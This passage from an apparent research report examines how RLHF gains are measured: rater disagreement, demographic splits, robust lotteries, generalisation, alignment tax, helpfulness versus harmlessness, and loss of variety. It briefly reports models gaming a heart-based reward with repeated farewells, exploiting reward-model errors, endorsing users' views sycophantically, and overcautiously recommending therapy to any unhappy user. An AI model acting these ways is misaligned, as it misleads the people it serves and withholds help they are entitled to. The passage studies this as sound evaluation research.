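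The gain may not hold for other raters, because the researchers and the raters often preferred different summaries. When choosing among four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46% of the time. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.47 among the researchers and 0.28 between researchers and raters.

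Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. But new raters from the same company might have used the same shortcut and liked the copied summaries just as much. A useful test needs raters who differ from the original ones in ways that could change their judgment, such as how carefully they read or how much they know.

### How an average hides a split

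A varied set of raters can still give a misleading result if the researcher reports only one number. Suppose a trained model wins 60% of its comparisons with the baseline. Perhaps everyone prefers it 60% of the time, or perhaps the raters divide like this:

| Raters | Share of raters | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% | 80% |
| Smaller group | 30% | 13% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% |

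The overall figure is an average of the groups' win rates, weighted by their shares:

$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.133 = 0.60$$

For nearly a third of these raters, training made the model much worse. The overall win rate also depends on how many raters came from each group. If the model's users divide equally between the two groups, its win rate is only 47%. It exceeds 50% only if the larger group makes up more than 55% of users.

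The split may not be visible in overall agreement between raters. If raters judge independently and every prompt has the same win rates, two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time, whether they all have the same 60% preference or divide as in the table. With that division, agreement would be 68% within the larger group, 77% within the smaller one, and 28% between members of different groups.

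A researcher who records which rater made each judgment can look for a split among raters without knowing anything else about them. Suppose each rater judges 30 pairs and has a true preference of 60%. About 95% of raters would then have win rates between 42% and 78%, so a cluster near 13% would be easy to see.

A single reward model trained on these choices would usually score the larger group's favoured answers higher, and RLHF would then make those answers more common for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most of their comparisons because of cost, but they note that repeated judgments could reveal where one model is unlikely to suit everybody. They also suggest giving a minority group's preferences more weight when the text especially affects that group.

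### Age, politics and country

Several large datasets now record who made each judgment. They compare finished models with one another, so they show how much preferences vary between groups but not whether the gain from RLHF varies.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study by the research recruitment company Prolific. It had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and covered 28 models. Participants chose their own subject and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. They then chose the better model or declared a tie.

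The researchers compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank.

| Characteristic | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Preferences differed enough between age groups to change which model came first. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34. Among those aged 55 and over, it came fifth and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. In Britain, Magistral Medium came second among the youngest group and tenth among the oldest.

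Ranks can exaggerate small differences in quality, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The study recruited 22 groups, and each supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. This averages about 130 to 190 per model, enough to estimate a win rate within a group to about 7 to 9 percentage points. The researchers improved this precision by analysing all the groups together. Their formula gives each model a general strength, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. This also helps to separate the effect of age from that of politics if younger people vote differently.

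Participants chose their own subjects, so the differences between age groups may partly reflect what people asked about. An average shift of one or two places, as with politics and ethnicity, could easily change the order of two closely matched models. Such a shift is much weaker evidence that any group would reject a gain as large as InstructGPT's over GPT-3.

The earlier PRISM dataset covers more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models in late 2023. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among those in the United States.

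Some of these shifts may be noise. In Kirk and colleagues' random samples of 100 participants, preferences were spread fairly evenly across the ten leading models, so the order within a small regional group could change a good deal by chance. Rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well when people raised controversial topics but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The researchers balanced the types of conversation before comparing groups. They also found that people still disagreed when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

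Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped votes from the public site LMArena by the language of the prompt. They then calculated how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour different models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, this happened 42% to 47% of the time, usually because voters favoured one model on English prompts and the other on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian.

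Those five pairs are extreme cases, and the voters' tastes may not have differed. If one model writes better English and the other writes better Polish, people using English and people using Polish will choose different winners even if they value the same things.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, dealt with this by giving everyone the same answers, professionally translated. The Meta team surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to faith and another offer secular advice.

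People within each of the five countries disagreed widely about which values they preferred, so recruiting raters from more countries is not enough if those raters all hold similar views.

The researchers also gave 21 models the prompts in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preference scores that matched, meaning scores at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest among the models. The other 59% may still have found the models helpful. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how many people were content with a typical model.

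### Experts and lay raters

Expertise can matter more than age or nationality when an answer's faults are hard to see. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support by having GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist.

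Two model judges then assessed whether each reply offered comfort, whether it suggested another way of seeing the situation, and whether it endorsed the writer's view of what had happened or who was to blame. Both the friend and the therapist gave more comfort than the default version. But the friend endorsed the writer's view more often and suggested fewer alternatives, while the therapist did the reverse.

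Lay raters found the different versions similarly helpful. Their majority vote detected only 60% of the cases of endorsement that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly ruled out endorsement in 86% of the cases without it.

With those error rates, lay raters would miss much of a change in a model's behaviour. If RLHF raised the share of replies that endorse the writer's view from 20% to 40%, lay raters would report a rise from about 23% to 32%, which is less than half the true increase.

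Chi and colleagues did not test RLHF or show that the friend's replies harmed anyone. They think endorsement could plausibly make a conflict worse, but someone who has been badly treated may be right about who is to blame. They recommend measuring specific behaviours as well as preferences. Experts need not make every judgment, since the two model judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters.

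In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians rated models' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated all the models favourably and saw little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more complete and accurate, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate.

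In the ChatGPT study, laypeople rated clarity while physicians rated accuracy and completeness. A thorough answer can be harder to read, so the result doesn't show that laypeople preferred worse medical advice. The study also had only 15 raters, and most of the laypeople were young and lived in Europe, so it can't show how patients and doctors differ in general.

Programming presents a similar difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which InstructGPT explains what a list does in a short program. The explanation is fluent, but they note that it isn't quite correct. A rater who can't program would have to judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds.

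Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked. This prevents uninformed judgments, but it also removes some specialist requests from the win rate. Hiring software engineers to judge code, as NVIDIA did, avoids both problems. However, RealHumanEval showed that even programmers' preferences can be a poor guide to their productivity.

### Paid raters and users

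Unlike paid raters, who follow instructions, users judge whether an answer served their own purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to learn directly from users of Meta's chatbot, who could attach a heart to any reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on paid raters' choices. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

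| Version | Weight on hearts | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Change in rate of hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +28% |

These increases are relative, so if the baseline received hearts on 0.1% of replies, the aggressive version received them on about 0.13%. Each version answered at least a million prompts. With exactly a million replies each, the larger increase would be hard to explain by chance, but the smaller one would only just be statistically significant.

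In the detailed results, helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and both new versions scored lower on safety. The researchers nevertheless say in their introduction that the model maintained both. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model could also learn to collect them with repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

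The users' reactions were nevertheless consistent enough to predict. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that the researchers had not trained to get hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. Even with only ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99. Preferences learned from some users thus predicted other users' reactions well, but a reward model can do this and still measure something much narrower than helpfulness.

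Users gave the chatbot hearts most often in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and they often used them to end a conversation warmly. Someone who gets a correct answer to a tax question may leave without giving one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to come back. This correlation doesn't show that the hearts, or the replies that received them, caused people to return.

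The experiment doesn't directly measure disagreement between users and paid raters, because the users gave hearts while a reward model estimated what paid raters would choose. A direct test would ask both groups the same question about the same pairs of replies. Users could judge replies to their own requests, and paid raters could judge the same replies without knowing the users' choices.

### Remedies

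The simplest remedy is to publish results by group and adjust the overall figure to match the population that will use the model. Petrova and colleagues did this with census data for the United States and Britain. In the averaging example, reweighting would reveal the loss if the two groups were equally common among users. But reweighting alone doesn't help the smaller group. If that group really made up 30% of users, the adjusted win rate would still be 60%.

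Recruiting a broader set of raters can lead to better choices of model. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of participants, had each panel choose one model for everybody, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the American sample, panels of men chose models that suited the population as a whole less well than the models chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole well but left non-white participants worse off.

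No panel could find a model that suited everyone. Even the best choice for the American sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three other models.

Khalaf and colleagues propose using several models instead. Their method, called a robust lottery, assigns each request to a model at random, with probabilities that protect the worst-served group. In its most cautious form, it solves

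$$\max_p\ \min_{g,\,j}\ \sum_i p_i\,P_g(i \succ j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of using model $i$, and $P_g(i \succ j)$ is its win rate against model $j$ in group $g$. A model has a 50% win rate against itself. The method maximizes the lowest win rate that any group gives the mixture against any single model.

In the averaging example, the lottery would use the trained model for 45% of requests and the baseline for the rest. The table shows each group's lowest win rate against either model.

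| Model used | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Always the trained model | 50% | 13% |
| Always the baseline | 20% | 50% |
| Trained model 45% of the time | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Each group's favourite | 50% | 50% |

The lottery protects the smaller group but makes the larger group worse off. If the developer knows which model each person prefers, giving them that model is better for both groups. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest a model that can adapt to different groups' preferences. They warn that such models could still affect people outside those groups, and that somebody has to decide which groups to represent.

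Khalaf and colleagues tested the lottery on LMArena votes that they had not used to calculate the probabilities. Without protection for smaller groups, the calculation assigned every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version divided requests among several models, which raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. But the method only selects among finished models, so it can't provide a kind of answer that none of them gives.

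Zhang and colleagues address that problem at the stage when the developer collects training data. Even a very diverse group of raters can't reveal which other values they prefer if all the answers they see express similar values. The usual method is to generate each answer separately, but sets of four produced this way included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

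They then trained models to favour particular values, using the same prompts with each kind of answer set. With separately generated answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied answers, their win rates rose to about 70–90%. Varied answers from a single model worked better than separately generated answers from 21 models.

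A model judge both chose the preferred answers for training and decided which model won, so the experiment shows that varied answers make different values easier to learn, but not that people find the resulting models more helpful. Varied answers also make different values easier to detect in tests with new raters. If the trained model and its baseline give similar answers to the person struggling with a loss, the win rate may be the same among religious and secular raters, even though many of them would have preferred an answthat neither model gave.

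## Testing whether the gain holds on other tasks

A win rate also depends on what people ask the models to do. To test whether a gain holds on other tasks, a researcher keeps the trained model, the baseline and the judges the same and changes the prompts. The table shows four kinds of change for an imaginary model trained on English questions about pets.

| New prompts | Example | What a gain would show |
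|---|---|---|
| The same kind | Another owner asks how to introduce a cat and a dog | Training did more than fit particular prompts |
| A new domain | A tenant asks how to deal with a noisy neighbour | The model learned something about giving advice |
| A new language | An owner asks about the cat and dog in Polish | The improvement doesn't depend on English |
| A checkable answer | An owner asks how much a 12-kilogram dog should eat at 20 grams per kilogram | Answers are right more often, as well as better liked |

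### New prompts of the same kind

Ouyang and colleagues divided OpenAI's prompts by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. They also took at most 200 prompts from each customer and removed many near-duplicates. A customer may send the same template hundreds of times with a few words changed, so a random split would have left some test prompts almost identical to training prompts.

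InstructGPT also kept its lead on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although its larger versions did slightly worse on them. But these prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, so the result is only weak evidence that the lead would hold for people with quite different requests.

Even on familiar tasks, a model can fail on types of prompts that were rare in training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model never learned to challenge one.

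Reward models can make mistakes on one kind of post that an average over all forums would hide. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, but one forum in the 2020 summarisation data is for embarrassing stories. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries from that forum. Their smaller reward model preferred the summary with the pointless question about two-thirds of the time, while the larger one preferred the original about three-quarters of the time.

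Theory also gives some reason to expect gains to hold on similar prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how far performance can fall between training data and new data. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the training data cover the important features. A guarantee of this type normally covers only new data from the same source, so it wouldn't apply to the tenant's question or the one in Polish.

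### How the mix of prompts sets the total

An overall win rate averages over types of prompt, as it does over groups of raters, so it depends on how common each type is in the test. Suppose a trained model wins 75% of comparisons on open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or ideas, and 55% on everything else. These win rates are hypothetical, but the first row of the table uses the real share of open-ended prompts in InstructGPT's data.

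| Share of open-ended prompts | Calculation | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.57 × 75% + 0.43 × 55% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 55% | 57% |

The same model's win rate is nine points lower because the test contains different prompts. If it won only 40% of the comparisons on other prompts, its overall win rates on the two tests would be 60% and 44%, so the first would show a gain and the second a loss.

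Readers can use results by type of task to recalculate the overall score for their own mix of tasks. In NVIDIA's 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a further round of RLHF, using three different reward models. They reported results by type of task for WildBench, a test graded by a language model.

| Type of task | Score before | Gain, English reward model | Gain, multilingual reward model | Gain, older reward model |
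|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 51.7 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Creative work | 55.5 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Information and advice | 54.8 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Planning and reasoning | 54.1 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Data analysis and maths | 48.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

All the scores rose, but data analysis and maths improved least with every reward model. With the English reward model, the gain on coding was more than twice as large. Wang and colleagues note that the model still trailed GPT-4o on data analysis, and suggest that their training comparisons included too few of these tasks. The coding results fit that explanation, since the English reward model was trained on almost 9,000 comparisons of code. However, the training prompts also differed between runs.

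### From Reddit posts to news articles

In their 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues tested RLHF in a new domain by having models trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. The summaries differed too much in length to compare easily in pairs, so raters scored each one from 1 to 7. The researchers told raters to pay less attention to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the articles' reference summaries had originally been bullet points.

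| Source of the news summaries | Average length, in characters | Average score | Change in score per extra 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion parameters | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
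| T5, supervised on news, 11 billion | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

RLHF on Reddit posts raised the larger model's score on news to 0.84 points above the supervised model's. This was close to the score of a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Supervised training to imitate Reddit posters left the larger model slightly below its pretrained version and the smaller one only slightly above.

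Length may account for part of the RLHF model's 0.84-point gain, because its summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised model's. The extra characters would explain about a fifth of the gain at the supervised model's rate of improvement per character, and half at the RLHF model's own rate.

Length also affects the comparison with models trained on news, which wrote much longer summaries. Where the lengths were similar, the RLHF model nearly matched T5, and Stiennon and colleagues suggest that it would have scored higher with longer summaries. But we can't determine from the table how much higher. Extending the model's rate in a straight line to 300 characters gives a score of 6.3, higher than anything in the table. The standard deviation of its summary lengths was only 30 characters, so almost none of its summaries were close enough to that length to test the prediction.

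More copying doesn't explain the larger RLHF model's gain. About 51% of the word pairs in its news summaries appeared in the same order in the article, compared with 57% for the supervised Reddit model and 69% for T5. But the smaller RLHF model copied more than its supervised counterpart.

Nearly matching the reference summaries is a modest result because some of them are flawed. Out of 143 comparisons, the researchers examined 20 in which raters had scored the article's first three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. In 13 of them, the reference summary left out a key point, often because the news site had written it for people who had already seen the headline. Ten reference summaries contained information that wasn't in the article.

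The reward model also did well on news, agreeing with raters' preferences 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement between raters. It had evidently learned something about summaries in general from the Reddit comparisons. But both tasks involved summarising English prose, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on summaries would also give better advice.

### Other languages

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and the evidence that its gains carried over to other languages consists of examples. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote it in French, but it answered a similar Swedish request mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate what the model could do and did not count how often it succeeded.

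Selected examples can also make the baseline look worse than it is. In one example, GPT-3 responded to a question about some code with a list of multiple-choice options, but the researchers note that it answers that question properly about half the time.

NVIDIA's multilingual reward model provides some indirect evidence. It was trained on comparisons in 13 languages, including Chinese, Korean and French but not English, and using it in training improved performance on every type of task in WildBench. Most WildBench requests are probably in English, so some of what the reward model learned probably carried over to a language missing from its comparisons. But Wang and colleagues don't break down the results by language.

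A proper test would use the same requests translated into each language, with fluent raters, and report a win rate for each language. It would also count replies in the wrong language separately. NVIDIA's team told its multilingual raters to penalise such replies, so a model could raise its win rate just by answering in Polish when asked in Polish.

### Losses on questions with checkable answers

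RLHF can make raters like a model more while making it worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They measured it on tests that predate RLHF for language models or were developed separately from it. The model answers questions about a passage in SQuAD and DROP, picks the most sensible continuation of a text in HellaSwag, and translates from French to English in the last test in the table.

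Each cell gives the score without worked examples in the prompt, followed by the score with them. All the models have 175 billion parameters.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
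| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the model's scores by about 21 points on SQuAD and 15 on translation. Most of those losses appeared after the supervised stage. On DROP, the model lost 14 points, nearly 12 of them during the supervised stage. This split between stages is approximate because the RLHF runs started from a slightly different supervised model that had trained for less time.

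Some of the losses come from how the tests mark answers. SQuAD and DROP compare the words of an answer with a short target. One DROP question asks which age group was the second largest, and the target is "25 to 44". A correct answer in a full sentence, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", scores only about 0.46 out of 1.

Worked examples show a model what form the answer should take. When the prompt included them, the supervised model's loss on DROP disappeared, so it could probably still answer the questions and had changed only how it answered. The RLHF model still scored well below GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD, so answer format doesn't explain all of its losses.

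The researchers reduced the losses by mixing ordinary language-model training into the RLHF stage. With $R(x,y)$ as the reward after the KL penalty, the model now maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$, and $\pi(z)$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning. This recovered about 78% of the loss on SQuAD without worked examples and 69% of the loss on translation, but only 15% on DROP. On HellaSwag, the model outperformed GPT-3.

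A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the researchers' smallest model, a penalty 100 times the usual size greatly reduced the reward but still did not restore the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly stop the model from changing on other kinds of text.

Raters preferred the models trained with and without pretraining updates about equally, even though the models differed by 16 points on SQuAD. A win rate on customers' prompts would therefore not have shown the large loss in reading comprehension.

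RLHF improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common myths. An automatic grader marked 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% of the supervised model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. But when the prompt also included an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain, InstructGPT's share fell to 32%, against 24% for GPT-3. More of InstructGPT's answers were true than GPT-3's, but many were no longer informative.

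### Why Anthropic's study found gains

Bai and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the average score of the small models. It raised the scores of the two largest when the prompt contained no worked examples, and left them about the same when examples were included. RLHF may therefore have mostly helped these models recognize what kind of answer was needed, which worked examples would also have done. The researchers concluded that RLHF does almost no harm to the performance of large models.

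Size alone can't explain why OpenAI's results differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times as big as Anthropic's, and without pretraining updates, its larger models lost more performance than its smaller ones. On SQuAD, the drop was about 7 points for the smallest model, 11 for the middle one and 21 for the largest.

The choice of tests probably matters more. In most of Anthropic's tests, the model chose among given answers, whereas OpenAI's largest losses came on tests where the model had to write the answer. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer. But the choice of tests can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included HellaSwag, where RLHF without pretraining updates lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model and raised the scores of Anthropic's large ones.

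The training also differed. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, while Anthropic trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that training against smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, so OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model may have learned to exploit more errors in its reward model. OpenAI's models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which alone caused some of the losses.

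Anthropic's raters had mostly judged answers from models with 52 billion parameters. The reward models therefore had more training on the kind of answers that large models write, which may partly explain why small models did badly. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

Both studies found that a large model can keep most of its earlier abilities, but they disagree about whether this takes extra work. OpenAI's final models included the pretraining updates. When given worked examples, they matched or beat GPT-3 on two of the four tests in the table and came within about three points on the others.

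### Programming and training on checkable answers

Programming tasks can show whether the gains from RLHF carry over to a skill that the human feedback barely covered. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly had little programming experience, and their conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues still found that RLHF modestly improved programming performance in their larger code models, though it made the small ones worse. When the prompts contained buggy code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from.

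A reward model trained on preferences about code may learn more about presentation than about correctness. NVIDIA asked its software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their comparisons picked the correct solution 54.8% of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test of judging ability where guessing scores 50%. This result is imprecise because scores on the coding part change in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies roughly 42 problems and a margin of error of 15 points. But on another test of the same ability, this reward model also scored below one trained only on science questions.

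Wang and colleagues suggest combining human feedback with data on correctness. They accept that automatic checks suit maths, logic and competitive programming, but argue for human feedback on tasks such as writing an engaging story, where a program can't check the pace or the plot. Ordinary programming needs both, because code that passes every test can still be hard for a colleague to read.

To compare training on human preferences with training on automatic checks, a researcher would train two copies of the same starting model, one each way, with equal budgets. Both copies would then attempt the same new programming problems. Hidden tests would measure correctness, and programmers who didn't know which copy had written which program would choose the one they would rather maintain. Reporting only one measure would favour the copy trained for it.

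### Long conversations and tasks with many steps

Most of the tests described so far evaluate a single reply, which may not show how well a model handles a long conversation. NVIDIA's comparisons include earlier turns, 3.5 on average, but raters judged only the last reply. A model could win that comparison and still forget something the user told it ten messages earlier.

The problem is greater for agents, models that carry out a task by taking many actions in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently, and the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54%. Raters who compared single steps would see almost no difference between the two models.

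Conversely, RLHF might make an agent's messages clearer and friendlier without helping it finish more tasks. Researchers should therefore count completed tasks and ask raters about the messages separately.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A gain in helpfulness may also not hold on harmful requests. If someone asks how to make a neighbour's dog ill, the reply that most fully answers the question is the worst one to give. Anthropic therefore collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers chose the better reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then counted as the worse one.

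Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned a rule that tended to prefer the worse reply. A model trained only on comparisons where the helpful reply won will favour detailed instructions for harming a dog, and one trained only on comparisons where the refusal won will favour refusing to help someone with a cat and a dog.

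Training on both kinds largely solved the problem, because the reward model could learn to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. Larger reward models did this better. The researchers also tried giving the harmlessness comparisons more weight, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but by only 1.5% for the largest.

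A good reward model did not guarantee a language model that balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful and earns a high harmlessness score, so training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. The harmlessness data also contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as explaining what is wrong with it, because crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply. The researchers partly corrected the imbalance by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

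A reward model can learn several things at once without this kind of conflict. When Bai and colleagues added the 2020 summarisation comparisons to their own, large reward models trained on the combined data did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

Training that puts helpfulness first can make a model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues compared the toxicity of InstructGPT and GPT-3 using an automatic score from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT scored 0.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.23. When it asked for the most biased and offensive language possible, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29.

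A single win rate over ordinary and harmful requests would depend on how many harmful ones the test contained. Reporting a separate figure for each, as Anthropic did, is better. Its crowdworkers found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful responses, while those trained for both goals were very helpful and much less harmful.

### Loss of variety

RLHF also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers measure variety with entropy:

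$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Suppose a model is asked for a bedtime story. If it chooses among four plots with equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If it chooses one plot 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. It says these models may also lose calibration, meaning the probabilities they assign to answers no longer match how often those answers are right.

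An ordinary win rate can't detect a loss of variety, because raters see only one answer from each model for each prompt. A model that reuses the same favourite plot may win every comparison, even though a parent who asks it for a new story each evening would notice the repetition within a week. NVIDIA's large gain on creative tasks could therefore have come with either more variety or less.

Low entropy can distort other tests. Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias by comparing how likely their models were to end sentences such as "The CEO was a" with different gendered words. After RLHF, the models were less than a tenth as likely to use any of these words, so the researchers had to reword the test because the comparison would have reflected mostly noise.

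In programming, less variety could mean fewer chances to find a solution. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would score 30% with one attempt and 97% with ten independent attempts. A model that always solves 40% of problems and never solves the rest would do better with one attempt, but would still score 40% with ten.

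Bai and colleagues tested for a loss of variety by giving each model up to 100 attempts per problem. They tried several settings for how much randomness each model used and chose the best for each. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts, so any loss of variety did not outweigh the improvement on these problems. The result doesn't show whether the same is true for stories, where there is no correct answer and variety is part of what people want. To measure variety in stories, a researcher could generate ten answers to each prompt from the models before and after RLHF, and ask raters how many of the ten were really different.

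## Testing whether the trained model's own choices are consistent

A model whose answers vary less will usually repeat its choices more often, whether or not those choices are good. This complicates tests of the third sense of preference consistency, whether a model's own choices agree with one another. The table lists four such tests for a model choosing between options, such as introducing the cat and dog slowly or feeding them side by side.

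| Test | What the researcher asks | Score | Expected score from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question ten times | Share of answers that match the most common one | About 62% |
| Rewording | The question in five different wordings | Share of questions on which at least four answers agree | 37.5% |
| Negation | Which option is better, then which is worse | Share of pairs on which the two answers fit together | 50% |
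| Transitivity | Every pair among five options | Share of sets whose choices fit a single ranking | About 12% |

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) applies this rewording score to dilemmas about whom to save. At least four of the five wordings produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases, about twice the rate expected from coin tosses. On negation, a model that ignores the change from "better" to "worse" and names the same option both times scores zero, which is worse than chance.

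### Counting cycles

Choices that don't fit a ranking contain at least one cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choices, and two of them are cycles. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle in about a quarter of all groups of three options. Ten options contain 120 such groups, so it would produce about 30 cycles, usually between 21 and 39.

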